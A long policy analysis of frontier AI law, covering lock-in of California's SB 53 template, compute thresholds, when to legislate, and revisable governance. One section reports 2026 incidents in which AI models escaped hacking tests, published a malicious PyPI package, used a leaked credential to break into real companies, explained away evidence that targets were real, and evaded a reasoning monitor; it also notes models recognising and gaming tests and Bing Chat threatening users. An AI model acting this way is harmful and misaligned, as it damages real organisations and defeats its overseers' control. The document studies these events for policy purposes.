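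The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone than markets to locking in weak designs. Laws don't face the competition that takes customers away from a company with a bad product. Voters struggle to tell which policy caused which result, politicians rarely look past the next election, and lawmakers often deliberately make laws hard to repeal.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1990 that David's story was mostly a myth. The best-known evidence for Dvorak's keyboard came from a poorly controlled Navy study, and a government trial in 1956 found no benefit in retraining typists. An old design may survive because it is good enough, or because a better one isn't worth switching to. In later work, they called an outcome truly inefficient only when people could have recognized a better option and gained by choosing it.

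Their objection suggests a stricter test. A design has locked in if it persists although people know of a better one, if the difficulty of switching explains why they haven't adopted the better one, and if switching has become harder since the design was first adopted. If companies defeated a strict rule before any state had a law and defeat it again afterwards for the same reasons, the template had little to do with the second defeat.

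### How one number spread

The compute threshold is the rule that has lasted longest. All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of weights times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it was trained on. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the state laws' threshold.

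*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's science service, gives practical reasons why regulators like to use training compute as a measure. A developer knows the amount before it releases a model, outsiders can in principle check it, and it points to the companies with the most money. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable.

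The American threshold of 10^26 comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. It was a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined better criteria. As late as July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described the threshold as meant to rise so that it would affect only a few frontier systems.

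President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but by then state legislators had copied its computing threshold. California's SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the threshold from 2027. SB 53 kept the threshold but gave no agency the power to change it. The state's Department of Technology recommends changes every year, and only the legislature can make them. According to CSIS, an earlier draft also required the attorney general to tell the legislature if developers outside the law's scope might pose a catastrophic risk, but legislators dropped that requirement. These decisions went against recent advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which warned that early choices can create lasting path dependencies and said lawmakers should be able to replace a threshold's metric as well as its value.

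The EU made its threshold much easier to change, since the European Commission can move it without new legislation. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 catches older models that probably pose no such risk. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April. *Beyond Training* (2026) still gave the threshold as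 10^25 in September.

Company frameworks mostly judge models by what they can do. Anthropic once used effective compute to schedule its tests, but not to decide which models were dangerous. State legislators copied the threshold of 10^26 training operations from the federal government, so if it turns out to be a lasting mistake, it would be little evidence against voluntary frameworks as a source of law.

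### How many models the thresholds cover

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models each compute threshold covers, because developers often publish too little to calculate it. The research group Epoch AI estimates some of the missing figures from models' test scores. For models with known figures, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so an underestimate by a factor of 2.2 would put the true figure above 10^26. CSIS counts GPT-4.5 as above that threshold.

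Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the number of models above such thresholds in future years, assuming the largest training runs would keep growing 4.6-fold each year.

| Source | Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI's list | Mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain cases | 2 with published estimates, one of them speculative |
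| CSIS, using Epoch AI's data | May 2026 | About 18 | 3 |
| Epoch AI's projection | Start of 2027 | Not given here | About 30, with a range of 10 to 80 |

The CSIS figures are almost certainly too low. By their count, only OpenAI and xAI have models covered by SB 53, yet Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with the law. The projection for 2030 is more than 200 models. California's revenue test would limit how many companies have the main duties, but the EU's rules for systemic risk have no such test, and their threshold is ten times lower.

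### Why training compute is a weakening measure

Suppose a model needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 to reach a dangerous level of ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of these rates, the requirement would fall 27-fold in three years, to about 4 × 10^24, which is below both the American and European thresholds. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months, which would reduce the requirement to about 2 × 10^25 over the same period.

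People who agree that a threshold is out of date can still disagree about whether to raise or lower it, because that depends on its purpose. A regulator that wants to catch every model with a certain ability has to keep lowering the threshold, and will eventually have to deal with many small developers. If the aim is to examine only the most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. Erben and colleagues favor this second use, with the threshold set to catch the top 10 to 20 models and reviewed twice a year.

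Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have made the measure even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives rough costs for a developer that would once have spent $200 million on the main training run and $2 million on later training. The developer could now get the same performance for about $20 million and $2 million. At that ratio, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations could need only about 1.1 × 10^25. GPT-5, OpenAI's best model in August 2025, probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was below the threshold that California adopted a month later. Epoch AI expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because developers would return to larger training runs once they had learned to scale up the new methods.

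Developers can also use more computation each time a model answers, for instance by having it make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that, with enough of this extra computation, a model trained with only 10^24 operations might have an ability that would take 10^26 to train into a model that answers in one pass. Neither the EU's threshold nor the one in Biden's order counted this extra computation. Legislators would find it hard to add, since one customer may use a thousand times as much as another on the same question.

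*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to check whether a developer's compute figure was accurate or whether the developer had disclosed every training run. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two estimates, one based on the hardware used and one based on the size of the model and its data, and investigating when they differ.

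Even so, training compute is probably still the best single measure available before anyone has tested a model. The better-known alternative is a threshold that an agency can adjust, together with a power to designate dangerous models below it. The EU already has both, so the difficulty of legislating cannot explain its delay in changing the threshold. Part of the reason is disagreement over whether to raise or lower it, and Bertuzzi's 2026 article points to another reason, the wish to keep the law predictable for companies.

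### A duty to publish with no minimum standard

The American laws have a more basic weakness in what they require of a framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that SB 53 would let a large developer write, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it does not think they matter.

An attorney general might reply that a company with no approach has not described its approach to the law's ten subjects. A more realistic danger is a framework that covers all ten subjects but commits the company to very little. The company could comply with the law by setting its biological threshold so high that no model is likely to reach it for years, explaining how it chose that level, and then following its framework.

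ARI wanted a federal law that would require reasonable safeguards, as New York's bill did before the governor had it rewritten, and let agencies turn the best industry practices into minimum standards. The usual reply is that any minimum written in 2025 would have been a guess. Reason Foundation argues similarly that AI researchers had no agreed standards for dangerous behavior, so it made sense to start with disclosure and use the information to write better rules later.

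Anthropic's experience supports the reply on numbers, since the company gave up its own test interval and safety margin after thirteen months. The reply is much weaker for security, where RAND had already published guidelines, and for filters against weapons requests, which Anthropic was running four months before the governor signed SB 53. Legislators could also have ruled out empty frameworks without guessing, by requiring each developer to name at least one test result that its models had not yet reached and the safeguards it would add when a model reached it. The European Code of Practice, published two months before the signing, already included a similar provision.

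The reply also assumes that lawmakers will learn something from disclosure. Reason Foundation itself worries that the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use could become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed.

A better design was therefore available, but SB 53 didn't necessarily lock in the weaker one. Companies were already fighting mandatory audits and broad safety duties before any state had a frontier AI law. CSIS suggests there may have been a "lock-in effect" afterwards, because the bills in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards SB 53 once its text was final. But New York's governor objected that her state's bill was too vague, and she might have vetoed it, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047, if she hadn't had California's text to fall back on. The timing alone therefore doesn't show whether SB 53 weakened New York's law or saved it.

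### What could make the template hard to change

Copying between legislatures has already spread at least one defect. California's definition of a critical safety incident failed to cover the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and New York had adopted the same definition a few months before. The case is worth watching because the defect is public and an earlier draft of SB 53 offers a possible fix. If both states still use the narrow definition several years from now, and officials say they can't change it without making state laws inconsistent, the early template will have locked in a weak design. Copying can also spread improvements. According to CSIS, California's final text lowered the number of deaths in its definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50, and New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts bill did the same.

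Compliance spending is a less convincing cause of lock-in. A typist in David's story had spent months learning a layout, and a chemical plant cannot easily move its equipment. A framework is easier to change because it is mostly a document and a set of staff procedures. Anthropic published nine versions of its own in under three years. Developers have disclosed little about what these laws cost them. Costs may become more of an obstacle to change once auditors have built businesses around checking one kind of document. Spending can also create support for stricter rules, as when OpenAI paid for new controls and then asked California to require similar ones of everybody.

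The shared vocabulary is closer to Arthur's model. Each state that uses California's definitions makes them more convenient for the next, because a developer can then write one framework for all of those states. Reason Foundation recommends that states keep their definitions of "frontier" aligned for this reason. It also complains that a fixed threshold will gradually stop matching the abilities it was meant to capture. Both points are fair, but together they mean that states can get stuck with an outdated threshold, because a state that corrects it on its own gives up some of the benefit of sharing one.

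Something similar could happen in Europe. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission has not yet requested formal technical standards for general-purpose models and points companies to the Code of Practice instead. By the time anyone drafts those standards, developers will have organized their work around the Code.

Federal override of state law is the most serious risk. ARI notes that California passes hundreds of substantial bills a year and can fix its own law fairly easily, while Congress may need years even when most members agree. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, it would make the template harder to correct and stop states from trying alternatives. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to be able to change which developers, incidents and framework elements the law covers. The June draft of the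 Great American AI Act would have allowed something like this, but the three main bills in December would not.

The template has also changed more than one would expect if it were already locked in. Illinois added yearly audits less than a year after California's governor signed SB 53, and California has since revisited outside testing. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have enacted laws based on independent verification organizations. In Congress, the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would make getting government approval or meeting federal standards the main duty.

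Most of the changes that have become law add to the template without changing its core, which political scientists call layering. Illinois's audits, for example, have the weakness that ARI described, because the developer still decides what to promise. The two federal bills would go further, but neither has become law.

### Form, contents, thresholds and safeguards

The case for lock-in differs between the four levels at which a law can borrow.

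| Level | Has the design persisted? | Is a better one known? | What explains the delay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Yes, in three states and the EU | Not clearly; legislators can add audits or approval to a published framework | There is little delay to explain |
| List of contents | Yes, the same ten subjects in all three states | Yes; the EU's Code adds measurable tiers and a promise not to proceed if risks are unacceptable | Mostly opposition that is older than the laws |
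| Thresholds | The compute threshold has; no state sets a capability threshold | For compute, a number that an agency can adjust; for capabilities, no tested level | Disagreement over which way to move the number, the need for new legislation in California, and the convenience of a common figure |
| Required safeguards | No state requires any | Yes for security and weapons filters, less so for other safeguards | Opposition, and doubts about writing technical rules into law |

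The form of early frameworks is the part most likely to become permanent, but it is also the least worrying, because lawmakers can later require companies that must publish a framework to meet a higher standard. Regulators would also need most of the same information under a licensing system.

The missing safeguards are a bigger problem, but "lock-in" doesn't describe it well. No developer has invested in the absence of a rule the way typists invested in learning QWERTY. Companies have an ordinary interest in avoiding safeguards they would have to pay for, and a legislature with enough votes could require weapons filters without dismantling anything already in place.

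The compute threshold comes closest to meeting all three parts of the test. California's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations by January 2027. If it advises a different measure and the legislature keeps the 10^26 figure because New York and Illinois use it, the legislature will have passed up a known improvement to keep a shared standard. If the legislature changes the number within a year or two, the threshold will have been a temporary estimate that stayed in law slightly too long.

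## When to turn voluntary practice into law

A legislature that fears getting stuck with a bad rule has a reason to wait until companies have learned more. But people go unprotected while it waits, and a bigger industry may be harder to regulate. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

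Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from lead in gasoline. By the time the damage was obvious, so much else depended on cars that changing them meant changing many other things.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could correct rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not expect to solve the problem. A decision is easy to correct if mistakes can be detected quickly and with little effort, do little damage in the meantime, and are easy to undo. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), argue that later writers have quoted the dilemma far more often than they have engaged with this answer. They also highlight his distrust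 of dominant experts. In the 1930s, one scientist had so much authority on lead in the environment that his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. AI companies have similar influence over the evidence about dangerous abilities, because they own the models and run most of the tests.

Both papers also find weaknesses in the answer. Genus and Stirling think small, reversible steps are poorly suited to urgent problems such as climate change, and the same could be true of AI. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and serious mistakes will be. Collingridge said such predictions were impossible early on.

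History is more encouraging than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, finds that governments have managed new technologies well when those technologies caused harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine may emit a pollutant that chemists already understand. Governments have done worse with technologies whose abilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". Frontier AI involves both kinds of risk. Theft of model weights is a familiar crime, while a model that evades its developer's control is new, so there is no reason to expect the right time to legislate to be the same for both.

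The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) restates the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognize a test and exploit loopholes in it. Knowledge may therefore not come with time, as Collingridge assumed it would, and a legislature that waits another year could know less about the newest models than it knew about the old ones.

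### A five-year example

Suppose a legislature is planning for the next five years. Each year, society loses 10 units under a wrong rule, 8 under no rule, and nothing under the right rule. If the legislature writes a rule today, it has a 50% chance of getting it wrong. After one year of learning, that chance falls to 20%.

| Choice | Expected cost, first year | Expected cost, next four years | Cost of revising | Total |
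| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rule now | 5 | 20 | None | 25 |
| Wait a year, then adopt a rule | 8 | 8 | None | 16 |
| Rule now, revised after a year | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 |

Waiting is much better than a fixed rule but slightly worse than one the legislature can revise. If having no rule causes a loss of 20 a year instead of 8, waiting causes a total loss of 28, which is more than even the fixed rule causes. People who disagree about whether to legislate may therefore agree about how uncertain the rules are and disagree only about how dangerous it is to have none.

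The result depends most on the assumption that people learn equally fast with or without a law. A law might slow learning, for instance if companies stop trying new safeguards and do only what it requires. If the chance of error under the law fell only to 0.3, the revisable rule would cost 19 and waiting would be better. But a law might also be the only way to learn anything, because companies keep their results private without one. If nobody learned anything during the year of waiting, waiting would cost 28.

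The example also assumes that legislators will revise the rule. If the chance that they never do is above one in ten, waiting costs less than the revisable rule. OSHA has barely changed its chemical safety standard since 1992, which suggests that this chance can be much higher. Croy's objection applies here too, since waiting also costs less if the revision costs more than 3 instead of the example's 2, and few legislatures could estimate that cost so precisely.

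The exercise also favors waiting by assuming that the legislature can pass a law as soon as it wants one and that no single year brings a disaster society cannot recover from. Collingridge would have objected to the whole exercise, because he thought nobody could put meaningful probabilities on such outcomes. The numbers are invented, so they cannot settle what to do about AI, but they show which facts would change the answer.

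### How much evidence to wait for

The debate over California's SB 1047 made "evidence-based policy" a slogan. In September 2024, the month of the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that lawmakers should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt "highly committal policy". A law that its writers do not understand can do more harm than good. They pointed out that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in President Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. Their warning has held up well, since American states later copied one of those thresholds.

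Lawmakers can put evidence first without waiting for casualties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Bommasani helped to write the next year, counts simulations, attacks by testers and the history of other industries as evidence, along with observed harm. It also recommends laws that produce new evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell go further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) and treat a lack of evidence as a reason to regulate. They argue that the existing evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Waiting for more evidence can also delay regulation, as it did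 for years when the tobacco and fossil fuel industries kept asking for more proof. Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 paper did not disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors, which is a good reason to check its argument but not to dismiss it.

Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their models, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as requirements for nutrition labels do for food companies. They accept that ignorance can justify delaying substantive rules, but argue that it makes process rules more urgent because these produce the missing information. They list fifteen process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count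 in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest, because Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more disclosure and perhaps a register of powerful models. American states have since adopted several of the measures. Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma.

But a process rule can fail to produce information, as SB 53 did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Companies that are required to keep their promises can also respond by making vaguer ones. One of the fifteen measures might help, because it would let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. A company with an unusually vague framework would then risk doing worse in court. None of the seven jurisdictions in the comparison had adopted this measure.

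Casper and colleagues expect process rules to be cheap, partly because the leading developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. They are probably right about the largest companies. But the food safety rules, which also mostly required plans and records, cost small plants several times as much per pound of meat as large ones.

Legislators can also write a rule now that takes effect only when a model meets some condition. Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments to policy responses. This closely resembles the companies' if-then commitments, according to a commentary in the newsletter Transformer. People who disagree about whether dangerous abilities will appear can still agree on how to respond if they do. If the abilities never appear, developers only have to plan and test.

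Writing the rule in advance also saves time. The commentator worried that Congress or a state might start work only after a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and then take another 24 months. In the five-year example, a two-year delay after the year of learning would leave three years without a rule, and the loss from waiting would rise from 16 to 28.

But the commentator thought it was too early to put specific triggers into law, because nobody knew enough about which abilities to look for or how to test for them. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests support this, although legislators could still set a trigger for when a developer can no longer show that the risk is low. They could also use events as triggers, such as a model breaking into a real company's systems, since events are usually easier to define than abilities.

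### What the 2026 incidents showed

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions.

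In Anthropic's own cases, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test setup had left it connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked a password or similar credential, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target.

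In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that account and concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 case and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

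A legislature that acted on the July explanation might have required only that tests be better isolated from the internet. After September, it would also have wanted some check on how recklessly models pursue a task. This is a good reason to wait a few weeks for an investigation, but not to wait years.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, which had happened in January but wasn't noticed until August. A first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In this case, a law triggered by the discovery of a break-in would have been triggered seven months late, unless it also required developers to search for break-ins.

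How much these incidents should count depends on the proposed rule. They are strong enough evidence for legislators to require companies to search for such events and report them, without waiting for deaths or injuries. Only the companies had the records, and outsiders would probably never have heard of the January case without Anthropic's search.

The case for requiring secure tests is nearly as good. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if its partner had isolated the tests as intended. But OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test, so developers also need to monitor what their models are doing. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior in its own cases. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning described the situation as a simulation and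 the monitor treated it as one. A law could require monitoring and let developers choose which monitor to use.

The evidence does not yet support a rule barring the release of reckless models, because no test predicts reckless behavior well. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning. In a later simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. In a related simulation, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. These results don't show how often they would attack a real company. Legislators who want such a rule should wait for a test that can measure this, or let an agency set the limit once such a test exists.

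### Signs that a practice is ready for law

The testbed argument suggests three signs that a voluntary practice is ready to become a legal requirement: several developers use it, someone has measured its effect, and companies know what it costs. Three older rules show how well these signs would have worked.

| Rule | Did several companies use the practice? | Had anyone measured its effect? | Did anyone know the cost? | Result |
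| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plans for raw meat, 1996 | About 4 percent of plants | Not for raw meat | No; the yearly cost was more than seven times the forecast | Less Salmonella on chicken; an unclear effect on illness |
| Chemical process safety, 1992 | Many used parts of it | Only in companies that had volunteered | OSHA had a forecast | Nobody has shown the large fall in injuries that OSHA predicted |
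| Banks' models of trading risk, 1996 | Yes | Yes, against daily losses | Yes, at banks that already ran them | Many models underestimated risk before the 2008 crisis |

The meat rule failed all three tests, yet its estimated health benefits were several times its yearly cost. Those estimates are uncertain, but a government that insisted on passing every test would have waited years after the Jack in the Box outbreak to regulate the plants. The trading models that banks had developed for their own use passed all three tests but still caused problems. The later German study of loans found that risk estimates became less reliable when they determined how much capital a bank needed. Legislators should therefore ask whether a measurement will remain reliable once a company can lose money by reporting a bad result.

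Wide use is the least informative sign that a practice is ready to become law. A practice may spread because it is cheap, and if lawmakers waited for wide use, companies could block any rule by refusing to try the practice. The table shows how these signs apply to practices that AI laws might require.

| Practice | Do several developers use it? | Has anyone measured its effect? | Do companies know the cost? |
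| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published framework | Yes, twelve | No | Probably; it is mostly documents and staff time |
| Filters for weapons requests | Yes | Partly; testers can measure how hard they are to beat, but not how many attacks they prevent | Yes at Anthropic, which found it reasonable |
| Isolated and monitored hacking tests | Yes, but not reliably | Partly, by replaying the 2026 incidents | Not publicly |
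| Yearly outside audits | Six companies promised in September to use auditors | No | No |
| A pause at a fixed biological threshold | No | No | No; companies expect it to be high |

Three states already require developers to publish safety frameworks, although no one has measured the frameworks' effect. The requirement is defensible because it costs little and produces information. Weapons filters cost more and block some legitimate questions, but developers can quickly loosen or remove them if the law proves mistaken, so legislators could require large developers to use them now.

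A fixed biological threshold that forces a company to pause should meet a higher standard. A developer that pauses by mistake could lose its market position, and a later correction would not restore it. But a threshold set too high could allow an irreversible catastrophe, so the lack of a good test is a reason for governments to pay for one rather than wait for companies to develop it.

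## Laws designed to learn and be revised

A government that has to write a rule before it knows enough can plan from the start to revise it. In the best-known account of how to do this, experimentalist governance, Dorf and Sabel (1998) proposed that national bodies let local ones try their own solutions, on condition that they share what they learn. Agencies would then base their standards on the best practice anyone had found. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, found a similar pattern in European Union rules on subjects from drug approval to shipping.

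### The cycle

The process has four steps.

1. Central and local bodies agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress.
2. Local bodies choose their own means.
3. They report regularly, and their peers compare the results.
4. Together they revise the goals, the measures and the procedures.

One of the EU's goals is "good water status". Suppose one country taxes fertilizer to achieve it, while another bans fertilizer near rivers. Both report their pollution levels, and experts from other countries ask why one river is recovering faster. If they discover that the agreed measure of pollution misses an important pollutant, they change the measure.

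Local experience can therefore change the rules as well as the way people carry them out. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) call such rules "deliberately provisional" in *Experimentalist governance*. Provisional rules can still be binding. Under EU telecoms rules from 2002, national regulators had to show one another their draft measures, and the European Commission could make them withdraw some.

Sabel and Zeitlin say experimentalist governance is possible when policymakers recognize that they don't know how to reach their goals and no single actor can impose a solution. Frontier AI roughly meets both conditions. Legislators can't write good tests without the developers, and developers can weaken a bill but can't pass one. But these conditions don't guarantee success. Sabel and Zeitlin described how the European institutions were supposed to work and did not try to assess how well they worked, because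 the evidence was too thin.

### The penalty default

A company with something to hide has little reason to cooperate. In theory, the remedy is a penalty default, a fallback so unattractive that cooperation looks better. PEMANDU's *How Government is Learning to Deliver* (2013), a slide presentation, gives the example of dissolving schools that persistently fail to improve. The managers of a dissolved school lose control of what happens to them, which is worse for them than accepting advice.

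Suppose a developer thinks that sharing its test records would cost it $5 million in lost trade secrets. If the worst penalty for withholding them is a $1 million fine, it saves money by paying the fine. If withholding them instead carries a one in ten chance that a regulator will delay its next model, at a cost of $200 million, the expected cost is $20 million, and the developer should share them.

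Slides on the theory, published by the World Bank, reserve the penalty for participants who hoard or manipulate information, and then only if successively higher review bodies can't break the deadlock. The slides advise against using it to punish poor performance. Karnofsky's account of the pressure on Anthropic's risk assessors to find its models safe shows why. A fallback for AI should therefore punish a developer for concealing a dangerous result but not for reporting one.

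The EU had a mild penalty default while experts were drafting the Code of Practice. If they had not produced an adequate code by August 2025, the AI Act would have let the Commission write common rules itself. The American state laws have no such default, only fines.

### Leaks on Norwegian oil platforms

Norway's offshore oil industry shows the promise of this approach and where it tends to stall. The Petroleum Safety Authority sets general requirements and lets companies decide how to meet them. It refuses to endorse particular solutions, in case companies stop looking for better ones. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2018) argues that when neither the regulator nor companies know where the dangers are, the regulator must also get companies to report and investigate small failures before they become large ones.

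The authority had a good record. Norway had not had a rig disaster since 1980, when a platform capsized and killed 123 people. But in 2010, gas rose through a well to a platform in the Gullfaks field, and only a favorable wind prevented a catastrophe. Failures to manage information caused this near miss, and very similar failures had caused another in 2004. The authority had monitored each company closely but had not built a system for the companies to learn from one another.

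The industry did better with smaller leaks of oil and gas. Companies began to record leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second in 1996, and their frequency peaked in 2000. The authority traced many of them to badly trained workers and introduced courses on handling valves and other equipment. Leaks became less frequent while the authority's project and a parallel one by the industry association were under way, but then increased again.

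In 2011 the association started a closer study of 33 leaks. Manual work had caused 60 percent of them and faulty equipment 20 percent. Mistakes in the preparation, such as using an out-of-date drawing, accounted for 59 percent of the jobs that went wrong, and mistakes during the work itself for only 27 percent. Better training for the workers operating the valves could not have prevented most of these mistakes. The companies then agreed on a guide to good practice and a standard questionnaire for investigating leaks.

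This is close to the full cycle, since the companies measured a problem, tried a remedy, saw it fall short and changed both the remedy and the way they investigated. But the process depended on goodwill, because no company had to use the questionnaire or act on what others reported. Some kept their managers out of the discussions because they feared for their reputation or trade secrets. Sabel and colleagues thought the authority could have made participation compulsory under its existing powers, and called it an "entirely open question" whether a safer system would emerge.

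The economist Lori Bennear studied laws in 14 American states that required companies to plan how to reduce pollution. Toxic releases fell by 30 percent, but the effect lasted only six years. Companies noticed improvements they had overlooked when they first made their plans, but the requirement didn't make them keep looking for more. A law that requires AI developers to write a safety framework could have the same short-lived benefit.

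### Learning what works and learning what wins

A legislature can revise a law without having learned whether it works. In *Policy Learning and Failure* (1992), the political scientist Peter May distinguished learning which policies solve a problem from learning how to get a policy adopted, which he called political learning.

California's move from SB 1047 to SB 53 was mostly political learning. Senator Wiener learned what could become law from a veto and then from opponents' objections. No state had tried the audits in SB 53 when legislators removed them, so nobody could have learned that they failed. OpenAI's request for stricter monitoring and security rules, made after its agents broke into Hugging Face, had more to do with what works, as did Anthropic's decision to abandon its fixed test intervals. Lawmakers applied Anthropic's lesson only by not setting fixed intervals, and they may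 have had other reasons for that.

Peter Hall, another political scientist, distinguished three sizes of change in a 1993 study of British economic policy.

| What changes | Hall's British example | An example from AI law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settings | Tax and spending levels in a yearly budget | California raised its revenue test from $100 million to $500 million before passing SB 53 |
| Instruments | Cash limits on public spending, introduced in 1976 | Illinois added yearly outside audits |
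| Goals | Low inflation replaced low unemployment as the main aim | The SAFE AI Act would limit how fast models' capabilities grow, where state laws mainly require disclosure |

In Hall's account, officials and experts made most of the changes to policy settings and instruments. The goals changed after the old policies had visibly failed, through a public argument that an election helped to settle. An agency's yearly report may therefore be a good way to correct a compute threshold, but it is a poor way to decide whether AI development should slow down, and a review clause is unlikely to settle that question.

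### How the AI laws compare with the cycle

| Step | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared goals and measures | A definition of catastrophic risk, but no measure of success | The same | The same | Four risks that everyone must cover, with measurable tiers that each developer sets |
| Freedom to choose means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within more detailed rules |
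| Reports and comparison | Reports only | Reports only | Reports and audits, but no comparison | Full reports to the AI Office, which could compare them |
| Revision of the rules | Yearly advice from 2027 on whom the law covers | Yearly recommendations from 2028, and an office that can make rules | Yearly recommendations from 2029 | Reviews that the AI Office encourages |

All three states require large developers to review their own frameworks at least once a year. They differ more in how they plan to review the laws themselves. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to advise the legislature each year on three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not require advice on the definition of a critical safety incident, even though that definition's failure to cover the Hugging Face break-in is the law's best-known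 defect.

The department can only advise, even on the three definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law therefore has no comparison between companies and only part of the revision step.

New York improved the revision step. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires its new office to report every year on "recommended updates to this article", which could cover any part of the law. It also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law does not use. Comparison is again missing, but the office has what Davis Wright Tremaine calls broad rulemaking authority, so it could probably require companies to report their results in a common form.

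Illinois copied New York's clause on recommended updates, and it comes closest of the three states to making it possible to compare developers. It requires them to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which neither of the other states does, according to Wilson Sonsini. This will help only if the companies run similar tests. If one developer reports that its model completed 12 of 20 hacking tasks and another reports 40 percent on a different set, nobody can tell from those figures which model is more dangerous. The auditors won't solve this problem, because each of them checks one company against that company's own framework.

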